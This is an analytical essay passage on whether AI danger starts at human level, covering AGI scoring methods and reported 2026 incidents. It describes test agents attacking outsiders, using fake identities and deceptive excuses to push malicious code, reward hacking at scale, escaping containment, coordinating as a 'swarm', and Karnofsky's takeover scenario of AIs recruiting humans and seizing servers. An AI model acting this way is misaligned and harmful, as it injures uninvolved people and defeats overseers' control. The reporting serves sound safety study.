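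It is hard to see how any machine could pass this test, since a complete account of its mechanism will always exist in principle. A complete account of the brain would disqualify people too. Saying that a model "predicts the next piece of text" also explains less than it seems to, because it describes the goal of training but not how the trained model meets it. Bergen, one of the four San Diego academics, admits that researchers built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro argues that people repeatedly concede that some unfamiliar kind of mind performs well, then discount the performance as imitation. Vannacci's test comes close to this, but Maudlin's fake fruit does not, because he says what would change his mind. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

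### Whether general intelligence needs goals of its own

Chen and colleagues concede that present models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted. Even coding agents typically act only after a user sets a task. But they argue that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they picture as answering accurately when asked and otherwise doing nothing. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, which is a separate subject.

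Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought this much too quick. Plausibly, a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when it meets a new situation, and to pursue them flexibly. An unnamed commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* gives the fullest version of this objection, arguing that people call a response intelligent only relative to some goal. A calculator's goals are its user's, so any intelligence in its use belongs to the user. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so someone has to decide what is worth doing. If the machine cannot, its flexibility only gives a person more options to choose from. The Greeks believed that a god with his own purposes stood behind the Oracle.

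A reply on the same page cites evidence that language models plan before producing text, set themselves sub-goals in their written reasoning, and return to an earlier sub-goal when an approach fails. It adds that the lack of independent goals is more a product decision than a technical limit, because companies do not want software that invents its own goals in front of customers. Researchers have already built experimental agents that invent their own goals.

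The objection is a stronger argument against calling AI "general" than against calling it "intelligent". An assistant who does brilliant work when an employer assigns it, and nothing otherwise, is clearly intelligent but lacks something that most adults have. This gap matters less for judging danger than it does to philosophers, because a user can supply the overall goal in a sentence, and an agent that then chooses its own sub-goals can already go wrong in the ways Russell described.

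### Scoring AI with the tests psychologists use on people

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To assess this in parts rather than as a single verdict, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into many narrow ones. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing which test scores rise and fall together across large numbers of people.

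Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad domains and gave each a tenth of the total, so 100% means human level in every domain. They deliberately left out physical skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists six physical or sensory abilities, including touch and smell, that are in the human theory but not in the ten domains. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as naming the letter missing from "do_r", saying what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, or recalling the user's grocery list. The table gives the scores for two OpenAI models, out of 10 in each domain.

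| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New puzzles, planning, working out what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing items in mind | 2 | 4 |
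| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it learns from new experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently, without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | | **27** | **57** |

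The most striking entry is the zero for memory storage. A model's internal settings are frozen after training, so it learns nothing lasting from the people who use it. Developers work around this by giving the model a very long context (the text it can consider at once) and filling it with notes and documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to hide a weakness, and they doubt that this one would work for tasks that take weeks. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) thought ordinary engineering would close every other gap in the table, but that memory storage needed a breakthrough about as big as the one behind the first reasoning models.

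Several of the other low scores come from poor perception. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5 got 70.8% on a set of spatial reasoning problems, up from 43.8% for GPT-4o, while people average 88.9%. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as written descriptions instead of pictures, which suggests they could reason about the patterns but had trouble seeing them.

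The scoring is rough. Anyone can grade a model by hand, two graders may disagree, and the tasks are all in English. GPT-5 received none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts because it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on one test, but Anthropic's models at the time made up answers much less often. Testing a different model in 2025 might therefore have produced a different profile.

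### What an average hides

Adding up scores from ten domains treats a point in one as equal to a point in any other. Reynolds (2025) objected in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system that scored 90% for speed and zero for memory storage would still earn 9 points towards general intelligence from speed, though it could retain nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they advised reporting the score for each domain.

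How much one weakness lowers the overall score depends on the kind of average. A system that scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean (the sum divided by ten) of 90, but a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) of 0, because multiplying anything by zero gives zero. Someone who uses the arithmetic mean assumes that strengths can make up for weaknesses, even a total failure in one domain, which the geometric mean counts as a failure overall.

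Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise based on a family of averages that includes both the arithmetic and geometric means. Fourati raises each score to a power *p*, takes the ordinary average of the results, and raises that to the power 1/*p*. This gives the arithmetic mean at *p* = 1, approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more, at *p* = −1. The final score is the average of these values over all *p* from −1 to 1. Because a single score of zero would make the value zero for the entire half of that range from −1 to 0, Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million.

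The table shows his results for the two models. His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, while Hendrycks and colleagues report 57%. The last column applies the same formulas to the system that is perfect in nine domains and fails in the tenth.

| Kind of average | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | Nine domains at 100, one at 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 81 |
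| Geometric mean (*p* = 0), zeros replaced | 0 | 16 | 25 |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1), zeros replaced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined score | 7 | 24 | 38 |

The same test results put GPT-5 either more than halfway to human level or about a quarter of the way there. The lower figure is not obviously more accurate. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% is above zero only because the calculation replaces scores of zero with one in a million, and using one in a thousand instead would roughly double it. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to the weakest domain. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30% would add 3 points to its arithmetic mean but raise its geometric mean to about 54%.

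Fourati supported the lower figure by pointing to ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Versions of GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on it, much nearer to 24% than to 58%. But by April 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on the same test, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. A system without lasting memory cannot score above about 38% on Fourati's measure, so unless GPT-5.5 had also acquired such a memory, the earlier match between the ARC-AGI-2 scores and Fourati's lower figure was a coincidence.

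Strict averages also give odd results for people. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder that leaves people unable to form new memories, and said that such deficits do not stop someone being generally intelligent. A patient with no memory storage would have a true geometric mean of 0. Few doctors would conclude that the patient had no general intelligence, though they would worry about the patient living alone.

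### What AI could and could not do by late 2026

In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' project still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the top score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Those points can't be converted into percentages of human ability, so they can't be used to update the 57%.

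The length of the tasks that models can finish is easier to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Akimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.5 hours in February 2026, nearly two working days. The previous record, held by GPT-5.2, was 6.6 hours.

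AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. By October 2025, as Khoja and Hiscott noted, the best models had earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026, AI had proved some famous open problems. Early that year, it was still reasonable to play down AI's results on open problems. Many came from a long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a paper quoted on Leiter Reports found that several solutions announced as new were already in the literature. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that such results mostly recombined existing techniques at speed.

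The weaknesses are much more ordinary. In early 2026 Todd listed things that AI still did worse than almost all humans:

- managing a project that runs for more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom;
- navigating by sight, whether around a website or with a drone;
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it;
- learning from experience that no longer fits in its context;
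- knowing how confident to be in a statement.

Some of these have probably improved since, but the unreliability behind them remains. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, grants that models pass the Turing test and many other tests of human-like behaviour, but describes that behaviour as often brittle, since a small change in the wording of a problem can cause a model to make mistakes. It also describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which what a model says in text does not match what it does as an agent. *Position* (2026), which argues that AGI requires an explicit memory like the one the hippocampus provides in people, still treats the view that AGI has arrived as a minority one.

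Some gaps between AI and human performance may come from what people never write down. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter points out that language models decide court cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks judges decide some cases on policy or political grounds, but give only legal reasons in their published opinions. A reader replied that this shows the models' ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence, which is a fair point, but an employer or a litigant would still notice the gap.

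### What an uneven profile does to the argument

The claim that no machine has a human-like mind can mean that no machine matches people in everything, or that machines remain far below people in the abilities people associate with intelligence. Both were true in 2015, so nobody needed to choose between them, but only the first is still true.

Even if the claim is literally true, the argument also assumes that there will be a day when people can first build a human-like mind, because its fourth step dates the danger from that day. If human level is a profile of separate abilities, they will arrive one at a time, and some will far exceed human level before others begin to develop. Anyone who wants a single date has to choose which humans, which tasks and which kind of average to use, and GPT-5's scores show how much those choices can change the answer.

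It would make little sense to wait for a perfect score before taking safety precautions. A few of the missing points are for abilities such as telling which of two notes is higher, and a machine that could break into a power company's computers would be just as dangerous without that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI capable of starting a pandemic or attacking critical infrastructure as types that could arrive before or after AGI. Whether danger and generality really can arrive at different times is a question about particular abilities.

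Some of the gaps offer protection for now. A system that cannot learn from last month's experience, loses track of long projects and falls for simple scams would struggle to carry out a complicated plan against people trying to stop it. But that protection depends on a few weaknesses, and companies are working to remove most of them because customers want assistants that remember things and finish what they start.

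## Harm that AI systems have already done or attempted

In the summer of 2026, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents they were testing had attacked people and companies unconnected to the tests. All three had set the agents hacking exercises, but nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders.

Step 3 of the argument is that malicious AI is not a present danger. Whether these cases count against it depends on whether the harm came from misuse, misalignment or the AI's own malice.

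### Misuse by people

According to Veiga, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. The company thought the hackers very likely belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In a September 2026 threat report, it said it had blocked further attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

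A blocked attempt is good evidence that somebody wanted to do harm and expected AI to help. It is weaker evidence that the AI would have helped much, since states and criminals broke into computers and spied on people long before chatbots existed. Anthropic could also report only what it caught on its own service, which leaves out anyone who hid their purpose well or ran a downloadable model in private.

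*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, in the area where people most fear AI misuse. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result counts against the idea that a chatbot can enable an untrained person to make biological weapons. Good written advice is probably a poor substitute for laboratory practice. But the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and although it found "no significant difference", a trial of 153 people could have missed a modest benefit. The trial also doesn't establish how much a trained biologist would gain.

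The result also doesn't apply well to hacking, because an agent with a command line can do a hacker's work itself. The user's lack of skill therefore matters much less than it does in a laboratory, where a novice has to do the work by hand. The test incidents are good evidence of how far agents can get, because no human attacker was helping them.

### The attack on a software maintainer in AISI's test

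The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs of capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data (the flag) from a simulated network. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, spread over 10 of those runs, in which an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs.

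Most of the 19 actions belong to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that the real target might install. It chose a public project whose maintainer had no connection with the test. The agent submitted a malicious code change, then created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it.

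An outside developer looked at the code and warned that it was malicious. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent called the problem an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct it while trying to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the agent kept trying until its run reached the maximum length.

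The same effort included messages and files meant to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. In the other runs Anthropic examined, Mythos 5 published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's account. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

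UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm but still called the incident serious in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In its earlier report, the institute admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI ran the test under unusual conditions. To measure the most that the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the public versions. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The agents could reach the maintainer without escaping from anything.

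Some of the instructions were also wrong. XenoSpectrum reports that in ten of the Mythos 5 runs, the rules prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, and in seven of those the model tried to attack by the forbidden route. An impossible task may well push an agent towards worse methods. But AISI doesn't think the faulty instructions fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

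### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30 and found a fourth in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. As in AISI's test, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions. The table follows Anthropic's September account.

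| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public source of most Python software, and used credentials leaked by one system that installed it to enter a database | The 15 systems that installed the package, and a security vendor |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The company and its users |
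| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real | The account holders |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | The owners of those systems |

Unlike AISI's test, these exercises did real damage. A company is harmed when it loses records and strangers' software copies its users' data, however the model identified the company.

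The incidents were rare. They involved seven runs, four of them by Opus 4.7 against the same company, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about everyday use, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. When AISI gave Mythos 5 both a hard challenge and internet access, it overstepped in about one run in five.

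Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also tested its usual protections and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked the first three incidents in the table.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI involved many agents at once and began during a difficult hacking test called ExploitGym, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet and apart from one another, and they began using an improvised message board to share what they found.

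They then searched other companies' systems for solutions to their exercises. Their main target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and later broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

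The agents' motive, if they can be said to have one, was to cheat. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer by a shortcut. But some had read the test's published grading code and worked out that it also checked whether the solver had used the intended method. Many were therefore still attacking Hugging Face days after finding the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

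This is reward hacking on a much larger scale than the usual cases, in which a model looks up an answer or edits a test. It resembles the pattern Russell described, since the score measured only whether an agent solved its exercise and not what happened to Hugging Face.

OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards used in its public products. In a later experiment, running the model in the usual ChatGPT set-up, with its standing instructions, reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure, in the best case by more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but they were not running during the test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

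In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI sells AI, and a story about its models' frightening skill is partly an advertisement. But Hugging Face had publicly reported the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted its part, and METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. Hutchins may be right about the tone, but that casts little doubt on the facts.

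The incident also showed that poor memory provides less protection when agents can leave notes for one another. Agents often left their first notes outside their own workspace simply to remember things, but others who found the notes could carry on from where an earlier agent had stopped. The message board partly made up for each agent's lack of lasting memory.

### Recklessness and biased reasoning

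Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. The models' written reasoning repeatedly called the internet part of a simulation, and in July the company took this as evidence that the models believed it. By September it had changed its mind and diagnosed two faults in the models. One was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. The other was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing.

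Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also reran the incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, Mythos 5 had noted that its next step would work whether or not the setting was real.

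Opus 4.7 was reckless in a different way. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the company's systems. It almost never questioned that assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that stating the rules clearly would have prevented much of the damage.

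The internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a complete replica. When it eventually realised its mistake, it stopped attacking at once. In most of Anthropic's reruns it kept attacking, so the original stop is weak evidence of good judgement.

The models' behavior was partly excusable. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but not which systems were out of bounds, so they may have been slow to take seriously any signs that they were reaching real systems.

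AISI's follow-up work makes this excuse less convincing, at least for Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was fake. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was staged, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulation, though the year really was 2026. All of the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue.

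### Attacking while acknowledging the harm

Järviniemi and colleagues then replayed the attack on the maintainer in a simulation. On a long task, an agent works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited this summary to add as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some trials they let the model continue its task, and in others they interrupted it to ask about the situation.

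After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting preparation as continuing. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials. The direct order worked much better than the facts alone, but any failure to follow it is worrying.

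Six of the seven models in the researchers' main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The mismatch between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

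The experiment doesn't quite establish that these models knew they were hurting someone and didn't care. The question and the task went to separate copies of the model, and the copy doing the task might never have considered the maintainer. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Inattention would explain many of the rest.

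Even so, the result bears on Brooks's objection that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing people problems. When a person stopped Mythos 5 and asked, it could usually work out that an attack would hurt someone, but that understanding did little to change its behaviour while it was working. Developers who test a model's values by asking it questions may therefore learn little about what it will do twenty hours into a difficult job.

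### Whether the agents had goals of their own

In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. The models kept working on the exercise except when they tried to quit.

The other two organisations saw messier behaviour. In AISI's test, the agent attacking the maintainer edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it, and considered starting again under a new identity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* calls this the clearest case AISI had seen of sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. AISI explains the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The agent needed the maintainer's approval and was not going to get it by being honest.

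At OpenAI, some agents drifted away from their tasks altogether and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group, which several of them called a "swarm". One agent noted in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. This looks a lot like instrumental convergence, since access to more computers helps with almost any exercise. But the agents had picked up these aims from one another within a few days, and the aims still served the group's effort to pass a test.

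Agents also influenced one another's judgement. One wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. A group of agents can evidently do things that some members would have refused to do alone.

The influence did not work on all the agents. Some read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to join. Some of those who stayed argued against particular tactics, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither a single hostile intelligence nor a well-aligned one would behave this way.

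### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic tested later models in a simulated version of the exercise that could not be solved within the rules. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would harm real people.

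Järviniemi and colleagues ran a different test with 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main explanation in its written reasoning for not trying in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (%) | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical obstacles |
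| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical obstacles |

The last two rows have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier. The high figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of its task.

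Opus 5's rate was about 30% in Anthropic's test and 1% in AISI's. The tests differ in many ways, and neither rate is an estimate of how often the model would attack someone in real use.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Anthropic's newer models did better, but they disagree about why. Anthropic credits its training. It found that biased reasoning had fallen over successive models, and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it further on a separate test. AISI suspects that the newer models may have noticed they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly true, but if AISI's is, some of the improvement would disappear when a model thinks nobody is checking. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before release had given no warning of behaviour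 this severe.

### Incidents outside tests, and the evidence for malice

AISI said in August that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but two smaller cases suggest that milder versions occur there. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed one of them in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Someone in Australia asked an agent to reserve a place in an early morning gym class. According to media reports, the agent hacked into the gym's system and removed another person's booking, which the user had not intended. Schneier compared it to a genie that grants a wish in an unexpected way.

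In the other case, which looks more like spite, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him. Most people would call this malicious if a person did it. But Anthropic describes the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, which would make it a means of getting the code accepted. An agent imitating how people behave in online quarrels could also produce the same post, much as narrow training on bad code can lead a model to talk like a villain.

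No published investigation found an agent that harmed someone for the sake of harming them. The agents lied, stole data and pressured strangers, and in nearly every case their written reasoning tied these acts to finishing a task. That reasoning isn't fully reliable, as Mythos 5 showed, but some of the behaviour supports it. Opus 4.7 attacked less often once it had clues that the attacks were unauthorised, and an attacker who hated the company would not have cared about authorisation.

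### How much of "not a present danger" survives

Step 3 still holds if read literally. There is still no good evidence that any AI system has acted from malice, and if Searle is right about consciousness, no computer program could. But Brooks and Ng used the lack of malice to reassure people, and the events of 2025 and 2026 show that it offers little reassurance. Hackers used AI against about 30 organisations, agents with no evident ill will broke into real companies, and one model deleted a company's records.

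The broader claim that present AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself also holds up fairly well. Veiga cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts. The report found that current systems show early signs of some of the abilities that matter for a loss of control, but not at levels that could enable one. It described the likelihood, nature and timing of this risk as "unusually ambiguous".

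OpenAI was more worried in August, when it called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and said that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The difference is partly one of scale. OpenAI was describing agents that escape supervision for a while and do damage, which had just happened. A lasting loss of control would require agents that people could not stop, and the agents in these incidents fell well short of that. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alarm. The agents at OpenAI got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and OpenAI began shutting down the runs the day its security alert led it to investigate.

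Ordinary AI products pose much less risk to the public than these incidents alone would suggest, because the worst incidents happened in tests where people had removed the usual filters or left out monitoring. But this safety depends on safeguards, unlike the kind Brooks described. A Roomba could not have planned an attack on anyone, whereas Mythos 5 could, and a careful reviewer happened to read its code. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and people who run those models on their own computers can choose which safeguards to keep.

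## Whether danger begins at human level, before it or after it

According to step 4 of the argument, the danger begins when people can build a human-like mind. Some kinds of harm began earlier, since the agents that broke into companies in 2026 were well short of human level in memory and long-term planning. But a stolen database is far less serious than a catastrophe, and step 4 could still be right about the largest dangers, in which people lose control permanently.

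One could also doubt that human-level ability is enough to make an AI dangerous. The world already contains about eight billion human-level minds, some of them malevolent, and it has survived them. On this view, one human-level machine is no more dangerous than one more person, and it is at a disadvantage because it has no hands. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about machines that are very expensive to run. If people could run only a few, the world just after their arrival would be "virtually unchanged". Running a hundred million, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be more like doubling the US workforce.

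It is fair to compare one machine with one person, but there would probably soon be more than one machine. Raising and educating a person takes about twenty years, while copying a trained program takes as long as copying a file. The supply of computers would limit how many copies could run at once.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that AI systems were working together to overthrow humanity, and used numerical estimates to assess whether they could succeed. He assumed that each system could do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do, so none had to be superintelligent.

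Karnofsky assumed that training such a system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. If training took a year, the same computers could then run about 317 million copies at once for another year. If training took only three months, the computers would have to be four times as powerful, and they could run about 1.3 billion copies at once. For comparison, Karnofsky put the world's working-age population at about 5 billion.

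Karnofsky took these inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI might need, but he did not use its central values. He assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes ten times what the report expected to be available in 2036. Raising only the running figure to the central value would cut the number of copies to about 32 million. Karnofsky says that using the central values throughout would give more copies than his figure, because the report's central estimate for training is also higher.

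Known training runs are much smaller than 10³⁰ operations. The largest that Epoch AI lists among its key findings, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, though developers may have exceeded that since. If each copy needs as much computing as Karnofsky assumes, that amount would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. Oddly, his method therefore implies that the less computing it takes to train a human-level system, the fewer copies its training computers can run. But the copies could also run on other computers, so it makes more sense to estimate their number from the world's supply of AI chips.

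Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated for Epoch AI how many agents could run at once on the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027. They estimated how many chips manufacturers could make from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With today's most capable models, the agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about 4.2 times a 40-hour job, that would take about 33 million to 167 million agents.

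| Basis of the estimate | Copies running at once | Full-time workers supplying the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's inputs | 317 million | 1.3 billion |
| Grok 4's training run, at Karnofsky's running cost | 160,000 | 0.7 million |
| Chips made 2025–2027, most capable models | 33–167 million | 140–700 million |
| Chips made 2025–2027, a cheaper model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

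Karnofsky's 317 million falls between the figures for the most capable models and for the cheaper one, which is a good result for a rough calculation from 2022. The capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it had grown much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, a tenfold shortfall would last about eighteen months.

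But the two cases are less alike than they look. Karnofsky's copies can do any remote job, while Li and Bye counted sessions of present models, whose work varies in quality. They also assumed that all the chips run agents, and warned that delays in building data centres could leave some idle. These agents would also belong to many companies and work on unrelated tasks, so they would not be one population with a common purpose.

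### From numbers to power

A large number of copies could still be easy to switch off. Karnofsky replied that the AIs would need at least one "headquarters", a property where they could run servers safely. He suggested that they could recruit people with threats, lies or honest promises of better treatment later, and have these recruits rent servers in their own names. Or they could exploit security holes so that a company's servers appeared to be doing ordinary work. From there they could earn money, buy more computers and develop weapons.

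Limiting the number of copies might not help much. If human-level AI existed but people ran very little of it, anyone who could rent enough computers could create a large number of AIs. Karnofsky describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Even a single copy could be a spark if it broke into enough servers to duplicate itself.

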